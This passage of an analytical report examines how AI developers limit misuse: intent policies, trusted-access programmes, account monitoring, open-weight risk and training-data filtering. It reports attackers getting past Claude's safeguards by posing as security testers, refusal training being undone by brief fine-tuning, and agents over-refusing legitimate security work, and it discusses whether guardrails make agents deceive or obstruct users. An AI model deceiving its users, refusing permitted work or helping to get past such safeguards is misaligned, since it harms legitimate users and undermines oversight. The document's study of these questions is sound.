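| cleaning products | 400 | 600 | 3,400 | 500 | 0 |
| virus | 999 | 1 | −900,100 | 58,940 | 0 |

The two companies' methods complement each other here. Safe-completion training lets the model give a general answer, and the calculation over everyone who might send the request gives a reason to choose that answer. This calculation is a version of Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff between misuse and use that explicitly accounts for the mix of senders, and it depends on the same uncertain estimates of harm.

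The constitution's approach gives wording a limited role as evidence about who is likely to be asking, so a model may reasonably respond differently to alarming words. But if a model refuses the alarming version of the pyrogen question and answers the technical one, malicious users will start sending the technical one and will make up a larger share of the people asking it. Differences in wording are useful only while malicious users do not know about them or cannot imitate them. For dangerous enough information, a model should therefore give both versions the same answer, which is also what OpenAI's method aims for.

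Context that is harder to fake deserves more weight. If a hospital sets up a model for its pharmacists, questions about lethal doses of medicines probably come from a different group of people than they do on a public chatbot. An answer can therefore be right for the hospital's service but wrong for the public one. A fixed list of dangerous details would not account for this difference unless the policy allowed for it.

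### Intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Intent here mainly means what people want the model to do for them. A burglar's intent can be clear in this sense, so the model needs another reason to refuse him.

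That reason comes from a second value, minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Those consequences can be used to judge the answer as much as the user. For example, misuse of detailed instructions for making a pathogen can be foreseeable even when there is no reason to suspect the person who asked.

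A new subsection tells the model to use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. This could help with dual-use questions, since months of conversations about organising village firework displays are better evidence of intent than a one-sentence claim to be a professional. Such a history still isn't proof, because a patient attacker can create one.

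In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the previous one, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The red lines, which had not changed, rule out any use of the models to facilitate severe harms such as terrorism or the creation of biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Under the 2025 version, a model should follow instructions unless they fall into categories that call for "refusal or safe completion", so OpenAI had written the new method into its general rules within months of introducing it.

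Under the 2026 version, the model should seek clarification or offer safer alternatives when a request is ambiguous. The document also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The warning is about paternalism, but it applies equally to a model that decides from a few words that a hobbyist is a bomber. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Dual-use requests are among the difficult cases, so much still depends on the detailed policies for each category.

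OpenAI also gives the model less freedom to weigh harms and benefits for itself than the thousand-sender exercise does. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality at a very broad level. Mowshowitz describes a similar contrast between a Spec made of rules for action and a constitution that emphasises character and virtue. Rules are easier to predict and check, but OpenAI still has to make a moral judgement when it weighs harms against benefits to decide where "meaningful facilitation" begins.

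### Can misuse guardrails cause misalignment?

The drawback of safeguards discussed so far is that honest users lose help. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a LessWrong forum post, simeon_c (2026) argues that strong safeguards can also damage the model's behaviour more generally. The post responds to an incident in which AI agents would not do what the author's cofounder, known as Davidad, wanted, but it gives few details. The title alludes to the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back on board.

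According to the post, a model can resist persistent and skilful jailbreakers only if training makes it far more suspicious than any human, and that suspicion then spreads to legitimate work that resembles the forbidden tasks. The post calls these effects local "traumas" and says they can turn the model against its own user. It also links them to Omohundro drives, named after the researcher Steve Omohundro. These are tendencies, such as self-preservation and seeking power, that would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.

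The author proposes that developers remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters that run outside the model, and help companies adopt AI for defence. For biology, developers would keep the external classifiers but remove the safeguards trained into the model. The author accepts that this would give unskilled attackers better tools, and wants experiments before anyone decides to do it.

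Part of the argument is plausible. The pyrogen example shows that safety training can teach a model to react strongly to superficial features of a request, and over-refusal shows that this reaction can spread to harmless requests. But refusing too much is different from seeking power. In Shah and colleagues' terms, an agent that refuses legitimate security work because it was trained to be too cautious may be making a mistake, not knowingly defying its developer. The evidence of misalignment would be stronger if the agent deceived its user, or took drastic steps to stop him, after its developer had trained it not to.

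The post offers no measurements, and one incident cannot establish the cause. Its author also points out that recent incidents have clustered around cybersecurity. Guardrails could explain this, but so could the work itself. Agents doing security work often have hacking tools and tasks that reward getting past obstacles, so they have more opportunities to do something drastic. o3 also fits the theory poorly, since refusal training left it willing to give full instructions to anyone who used the right tone. However, the theory predicts trouble mainly for later models, which resist jailbreaks better.

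The post proposes three studies. In one, researchers would give a model tasks ranging from closely related to cybersecurity to unrelated, and measure misaligned behaviour on each. The author predicts that this behaviour would rise steeply near cybersecurity. To tell whether the guardrails or the work itself caused such a rise, the researchers would also have to give the same tasks to a model without the guardrails.

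In another, OpenAI and Anthropic would each calculate what fraction of recent serious cyberattacks had used its models, then double the figure to estimate the share for all closed models. If the result exceeded 50%, the author would consider the case for removing the built-in cyber safeguards obvious. This rule ignores the attacks that the safeguards prevented. Suppose 100 criminals try closed models and the safeguards stop 70 of them, while 20 others succeed with open-weight models. Closed models then account for 30 of the 50 successful attacks, or 60%, so the rule would favor removing the safeguards even though they had stopped 70 attacks.

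The third study, the most informative, would compare models with weaker and stronger built-in guardrails, running each with filters ranging from none to very strict. This could separate the effects of training from those of external filters. The author suspects, without much confidence, that filters alone may be enough to cause paranoia, because a triggered filter ends that running copy of the model. But a filter that acts only after training does not change the model's weights, so it could cause paranoia only if the model learned about the filter during training or could detect it while working.

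Researchers could also test whether the kind of safety training matters by comparing two models like those in OpenAI's controlled experiment, which differed only in whether they had learned to refuse requests or to complete them safely. If the refusal-trained model deceived or obstructed its users more often on legitimate security tasks, that would support the post's theory and suggest that developers could reduce the problem without removing the safeguards. Yuan and colleagues measured safety, severity and helpfulness but did not test for deception or obstruction.

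## False and verified identity: the 2025 espionage campaign and trusted access programmes

Safe completions and Anthropic's list of cyber activities are both ways to limit misuse without knowing who the user is. Knowing would often make it easier to decide whether to help, but users can lie. In 2025, a group of hackers told Anthropic's model Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic concluded that they were spies sponsored by the Chinese state.

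### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the company estimates that it did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

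Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

The false identity allowed the group to start the operation, but its sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, some organisations had already lost data. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection.

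Outside experts disputed how new and how autonomous the campaign was. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attacker. He said the techniques were all standard and existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had accelerated. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that people were playing him because they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning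 rules written to suit the companies they govern.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. On the question of autonomy, he conceded that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software framework that directed Claude, and had reviewed Claude's output before it moved to the next stage. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The figure of 80 to 90% therefore covers running the attacks but not preparing them.

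The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has not released. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, a choice of targets that suited the Ministry of State Security, and logs in which the hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and paused during a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen.

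These disputes affect how alarming the campaign is but matter less for the definition of misuse. Even if Claude saved the hackers far less work than Anthropic believes, they still got its help by lying about who they were, and Anthropic noticed only when it looked at the accounts' activity over time.

### What the pattern of an account can show

A real penetration tester also maps networks, looks for flaws and tries passwords. Anthropic found that each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude lacked the context that would have shown the tasks were part of an attack.

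An account's activity can reveal much more than the user's explanation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the users of 1,000 accounts ask for help with penetration tests and all say they have permission, but one is an attacker. Their claims don't distinguish the attacker from the 999 honest testers. Suppose also that the attacker's account probes dozens of unrelated organisations at once, and that 1% of the honest accounts do the same because they belong to large testing firms. A provider that looks for this pattern will find about 11 accounts, few enough for an investigator to examine. If the provider closed them all automatically, it would cut off about ten honest accounts to stop one attacker.

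A user's actions after getting in are further evidence of whether the owner gave permission. A tester normally needs to show only that a database was exposed, whereas the 2025 hackers had Claude extract the data and sort it by intelligence value. Even so, such behaviour does not prove that the owner refused permission.

Monitoring of this kind has since found a wide range of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Another group, of Chinese-speaking operators, had targeted about 50 organisations and continuously searched for flaws in security products. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic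 found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The analysis included only bans for which Anthropic had enough detail.

David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found the September report encouraging. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he points out that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts it described. But a provider can describe only the attempts it detects. Without an estimate of how many it misses, a long list of cases could mean that monitoring works well or that misuse is very common.

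Monitoring also takes time. Anthropic describes one criminal breach in which the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and another in which attackers used a stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes ten days can protect later victims but not the first. A provider could act sooner by suspending accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then suspend more legitimate users by mistake.

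Monitoring also reduces privacy, because to recognise a pattern the provider has to keep conversations and sometimes let its employees read them. This is a particular problem for defenders, whose conversations may describe unrepaired weaknesses in the computer systems of a hospital or a bank. Stored conversations like these would be valuable to the attackers the monitoring is meant to catch.

### Trusted Access for Cyber in May 2026

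With trusted access, the provider checks who users are and what work they do before it relaxes any safeguards. OpenAI began its programme for security work in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added higher levels of verification that unlock more capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May.

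| Level in May 2026 | Intended work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | general and programming work | standard |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | code review, sorting and confirming flaws, malware analysis, checking patches | fewer classifier refusals for verified defenders |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, limited preview | authorised penetration testing, red-teaming and controlled tests of exploits | most permissive, with stronger verification and account-level controls |

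OpenAI illustrates the levels with a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 either flags the request, or declines it and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines a follow-up request to try the exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts that request too.

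The wording of each request stays the same across the levels, and only the account changes. This addresses the problem in the dispute over "fix this code", where the wording could not settle whether the work was defensive. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable, so limiting access to it restricted what users were allowed to do with a model more than how capable a model they could use.

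OpenAI said that its safeguards would still block malicious activity by approved defenders, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Identifying the last of these requires knowing whether the system's owner has agreed to a test, which an identity check does not establish. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

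The programme also has to make sure that the person using the account is the one who passed the check. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on stricter account security. Organisations could instead attest that their own single sign-on system used phishing-resistant authentication. This kind of login, which can use a physical security key, does not work on a fake website, so an attacker cannot steal it there as he could a password.

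### Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially took a narrower approach. It decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon, and wanted the companies that maintain the most important software to fix it first.

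The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Ordinary security researchers could not apply for Mythos Preview by proving their identity, because Anthropic chose organisations for the systems they were responsible for. That responsibility is better evidence of a defensive purpose than proof of identity, but requiring it excludes almost everyone.

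On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These results show that the model was useful to defenders, but not how much of that benefit depended on restricting access. Partners could have found the same flaws with a public model, although attackers would have been searching at the same time.

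### Both programmes in late 2026

By autumn the two companies had similar tiered systems. OpenAI expanded its programme on 10 August under the name Daybreak, with two levels for approved users. Daybreak Blue gives them a general-purpose model without the classifiers that normally run alongside it, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so the change reorganised the existing programme.

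OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures that separate model-level from deployment-level controls unusually well. The company tested how often its models answered advanced security requests, such as how to get past a login or combine several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Controls | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | trained refusal and external classifiers | 1.5% |
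| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | trained refusal, classifiers removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | earlier model trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | model trained to refuse still less | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers raised the share of completed requests by half a percentage point, while changing the model raised it by 93 points. On these requests, the classifiers added almost nothing to trained refusal. They might still have blocked many of the requests without it, and they may matter more against an attacker who keeps rewording a refused request, which this test did not measure. The requests were also much more aggressive than the daily work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so an approved defender who mainly needs to analyse malware could gain a lot from Blue even though this table shows almost no difference.

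Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models refused defenders' requests at high rates. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Blue solved a problem that had left responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unable to use frontier models during an incident. He also argued that the most important controls for defence are in a company's own infrastructure, which can limit what an agent reaches when something goes wrong.

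Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program on 6 October and said existing Glasswing members would move to its highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, each of which includes Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | none by default for organisations | two days |
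| Red Team Access | authorised penetration tests, exploit development | organisations | 75 | two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | organisations | 25 | none |

Some uses remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Like OpenAI, Anthropic bars any request with stated malicious intent.

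For Defense Access, individuals need a government-issued photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also provide details such as a business registration number. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's internal testers, for instance, need proof of a security programme, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and evidence of their experience. This comes closer to checking authorisation than an identity document does. But the company confirms that it follows this practice and does not have to send Anthropic the permission for every test, so Anthropic still has to trust the customer after approving it.

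Under the programme's rules, trusted access and monitoring also depend on each other. Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models and use the programme internally. By default, the programme also requires that people can review automated safety flags. Only exempt organisations can use the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service, which does not yet support this review. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the loss of privacy while leaving a record to investigate.

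### Equivalents in biology

Biology has several trusted access schemes, but they are generally harder to enter. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company. OpenAI also asks applicants for trusted access in biology to verify their identity and affiliation, and to show that their research purpose fits their institution's mission. It admits that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

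OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for life-science research, as a preview to eligible institutions (*Request access*). A related OpenAI scheme serves vetted developers and government partners working on defences against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) notes that Anthropic has an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work does not carry over to biology, and Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for every tier of its cyber programme.

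Authorisation means something slightly different in cybersecurity and biology. A bank can consent to an attack on its own network, which makes the attack a test instead of a crime, but nobody can consent to an epidemic on behalf of the people who might catch the disease. The biology schemes therefore check the institution, research purpose and safety arrangements as evidence that an accident or theft is less likely. They suit universities and drug companies but offer little to a capable scientist without an institution.

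### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who cannot pass the check may use the account of someone who did. In an early example, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the same Bloomberg investigation, reported that they succeeded partly because one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group kept using the model, but apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

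The group's known activity plainly counts as misuse if misuse means breaching the provider's terms, but it does not if misuse requires harm or an intention to cause it. The distinction hardly matters for the programme's security, because someone with worse plans could have been admitted by the same route.

Stolen access is also common outside the restricted programmes. Software connects to a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic reports that criminals who steal a customer's key can sell it, use computing power that somebody else pays for, and hide their activity, because the provider's records attribute it to the customer. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In both cases the account's verified owner was a victim, so a better identity check at sign-up would not have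 helped.

The providers have tightened their rules in response to this risk. OpenAI required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys there from 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have forced the three-week attacker to steal a new key at least twice. The higher tiers add background checks and controlled devices. These measures make a stolen credential less useful, but most of them rely on the customer's attestation, and an employee who misuses his own access will pass every login test.

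People with bad intentions may also have genuine credentials. Two of the Chinese-speaking operators in Anthropic's September report were undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security at another, so an identity check would have found a real person with a plausible reason to ask about exploits. An extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected bug bounties, payments for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into. Such payments are normally good evidence of legitimate research. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring users after it admits them. Verification still helps, because it gives investigators a name and makes it harder for users to return after a ban.

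### Independent and foreign researchers

The checks that keep out criminals can also exclude defenders without a large employer. Under Anthropic's scheme, individuals can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are, so a freelance penetration tester who works alone does not qualify for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for it, but must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. OpenAI, by contrast, offers both Blue and Red to approved individuals.

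Access for less aggressive work can be easy to get. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an individual researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This is one favourable case from the programme's early weeks, and the researcher was willing to work under his own name. People who need the higher tier quickly, perhaps because an attack is under way, may have to wait longer, since Anthropic says that demand has pushed reviews beyond its two-week target. While they wait, Anthropic gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier.

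Both companies have also put money into wider access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* and *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describe a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects. These subsidies help defenders who can pass the checks but could not afford the model, but not freelance testers who are ineligible for access.

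Foreign users depend on the US government as well as the provider for access. DIGIT reported that after the June 2026 suspension, international partners in Glasswing had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with officials, although some US organisations already had it back. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A European power company that wants to test its grid with the least restricted version must therefore satisfy US officials, who have no responsibility for European electricity.

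The lower tiers are a partial answer. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, and OpenAI describes its subsidies as a global commitment. There is also a reasonable case for involving a government when a tool could help disable a power grid, because intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that a company does not. That argument would equally support involving the applicant's own government, but the published process does not mention doing so.

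### A few companies and one government

Access to the strongest models can affect which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The companies that grant access write the rules and judge the applications. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days but, under the programme's rules, cannot appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

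The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, developed this objection in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that export controls and restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and that officials can use safety measures to discipline a company they dislike. Countries that fear losing access may turn to Chinese models. The think tank accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind, but opposes restriction as a long-term policy.

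Since April, the providers have widened access rather than keeping it to a small group of favoured partners, which weakens the broadest version of this complaint. Mythos Preview was available to about 50 organisations at first and roughly 200 by June, and since October individuals have been able to apply for Mythos models. The objection remains strong for the highest tier, where a company and a government decide together who gets access and outsiders cannot see whom they reject. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large security projects. Such a body could also hear appeals and publish how many applicants it turned down, by country and type of organisation.

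The Stimson Center is also concerned that restricting models diverts money and attention from repairing software. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the most advanced ones. Counting from April 2026, that would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. The benefit of the restrictions then depends largely on how much defenders repair in those months, and so far flaws have been found faster than they have been fixed. In OpenAI's project with the security firm Trail of Bits and others, models and experts reviewed 41 open-source projects and identified 858 possible issues. They produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. Some of the remaining issues may be false alarms or duplicates, but until the real ones are fixed, anyone who finds them with another model can exploit them.

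## Open-weight models: when the provider cannot control use

Identity checks, account bans and tiered access work only while a model runs on computers its provider controls. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone can then download the model and run it elsewhere. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The release started a dispute over whether the US government should restrict such models.

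### What publication takes away

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can adapt them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw access or see how people use them. The same properties bring benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on a model that a commercial provider would have retired.

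Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as a safety classifier the developer published alongside the model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still recommends such safeguards because they prevent accidents, stop misuse by unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build into their products.

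A model released with open weights keeps its training to refuse requests, but further training can remove it. The institute reports that a few minutes of training on a few dozen examples can undo current methods, including those designed to resist tampering. The developer also can't fix a mistake in copies that are already public. Anthropic responded to the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 with a new classifier, but if the weights had been public, every existing copy would have still had its old safeguards or none at all.

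GovAI's August 2026 review, by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and others, covers five safeguards. Publishing a model's weights removes two of them, monitoring and access control, and means that users can reverse a third, post-training. The other two, filtering the training data and testing the model before release, still work because the developer still decides what the model learns and whether to publish it.

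Developers can release a model partially or in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and a developer can offer a model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. UK AISI's researchers rate curating the training data and giving auditors full access to the model among the most important techniques. Auditors who have the weights can retrain the model and see what an attacker would get, instead of only sending prompts and seeing how it behaves with its refusals in place.

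### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Refusal training is easy to reverse because it usually leaves the underlying knowledge intact. If the model never acquired the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder that is than reversing refusal training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used all the text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

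Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, using less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the main training documents. This probably removed a lot of harmless science, because when the researchers tried both versions in the last phase of training, the classifier kept nearly half of what the blocklist had caught.

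The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about information that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and made a second test that never presented the options together. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

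The filtered models showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The effect on legitimate virology work is less clear, because O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology knowledge. Those subjects overlapped too much with the questions about threats.

The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing.

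| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| multiple-choice questions | knows less than the unfiltered model | knows least |
| questions without visible options | no better than chance | slightly better than filtered models |
| further training on harmless text | knowledge stays out | protection soon fails |
| further training on related biology | resists up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | fails more than ten times sooner |
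| answer supplied in the prompt | uses it | usually fails to use it |

Companies routinely retrain open-weight models on their own documents, and this harmless retraining could accidentally remove the protection that circuit breaking provides.

Filtering the training data offers no protection when the model is given the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the passage without the model's help. That is true when the answer is a single fact, but a model may also explain a difficult paper to a novice or combine information from several papers.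 The provider of a closed model could use this weakness to control access, by filtering the training data and then opening a database of the missing material to trusted users only.

The resistance to retraining is large compared with that of earlier methods but small in absolute terms. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used roughly 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can manage 100 training steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good training material to be the scarcer resource, because WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how the effort put into such a collection relates to the attack's success.

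It's also uncertain how far the results extend to frontier models. The experimental models were weak even for their size and were not trained as chatbots. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from January 2026, reports that filtering individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. But it also reports that other researchers trained open models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models and recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. If that also works on filtered models, an attacker may not need dangerous training material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data interventions as potentially powerful but expensive, error-prone and slow to test.

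A filter that is hard to reverse would also be useful to a censor, which is the danger *Position* warns about. If a government made developers remove all mention of a massacre, most people who downloaded the model would struggle to restore that knowledge fully.

### Marginal risk

Whether to publish a model depends partly on what attackers could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk of intentional misuse that an open model adds beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. It resembles the uplift in Anthropic's jailbreak scale, but it also depends on how well society can defend itself.

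The analysis has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The six could still be right, but they had not shown that open models increased the risk. The paper then applies the steps to two cases as they stood in early 2024.

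| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| threat | lone hackers, small groups and states | individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| existing risk | attackers had used automated search tools for years | photo editing and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
| existing defences | the same search tools, bug bounties, layered security | removal by online platforms |
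| evidence of added risk | no known case of successful malicious use | many real incidents; non-experts can use models tuned to depict a particular person |
| new defences | AI helps defenders search and monitor their own systems | platforms can act against specially tuned models and the images, but cannot stop the spread of general ones |
| assumptions | defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | models already released will remain in use |

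Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for making fake intimate images. The models cannot be recalled in either case, so the difference comes from what potential victims can do to protect themselves. A company can run the same tool on its own code and fix what it finds, but having the image model does not help a woman whose face appears in a fake image.

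The marginal risk of an open release depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt an attack, and that 100 succeed with older tools, 300 with a safeguarded closed model, and 500 with an open model. The open release adds 400 successful attacks compared with older tools, but only 200 if the closed model is already on sale. If defenders then repair enough software to stop four in five of these attacks, whatever tool the attacker used, the 200 falls to 40.

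Closed models are an imperfect baseline for comparison with open-weight models because their safeguards can be bypassed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Publishing a model's weights therefore removes safeguards that were only partly effective, though the provider of a closed model can still close the account of someone who keeps trying.

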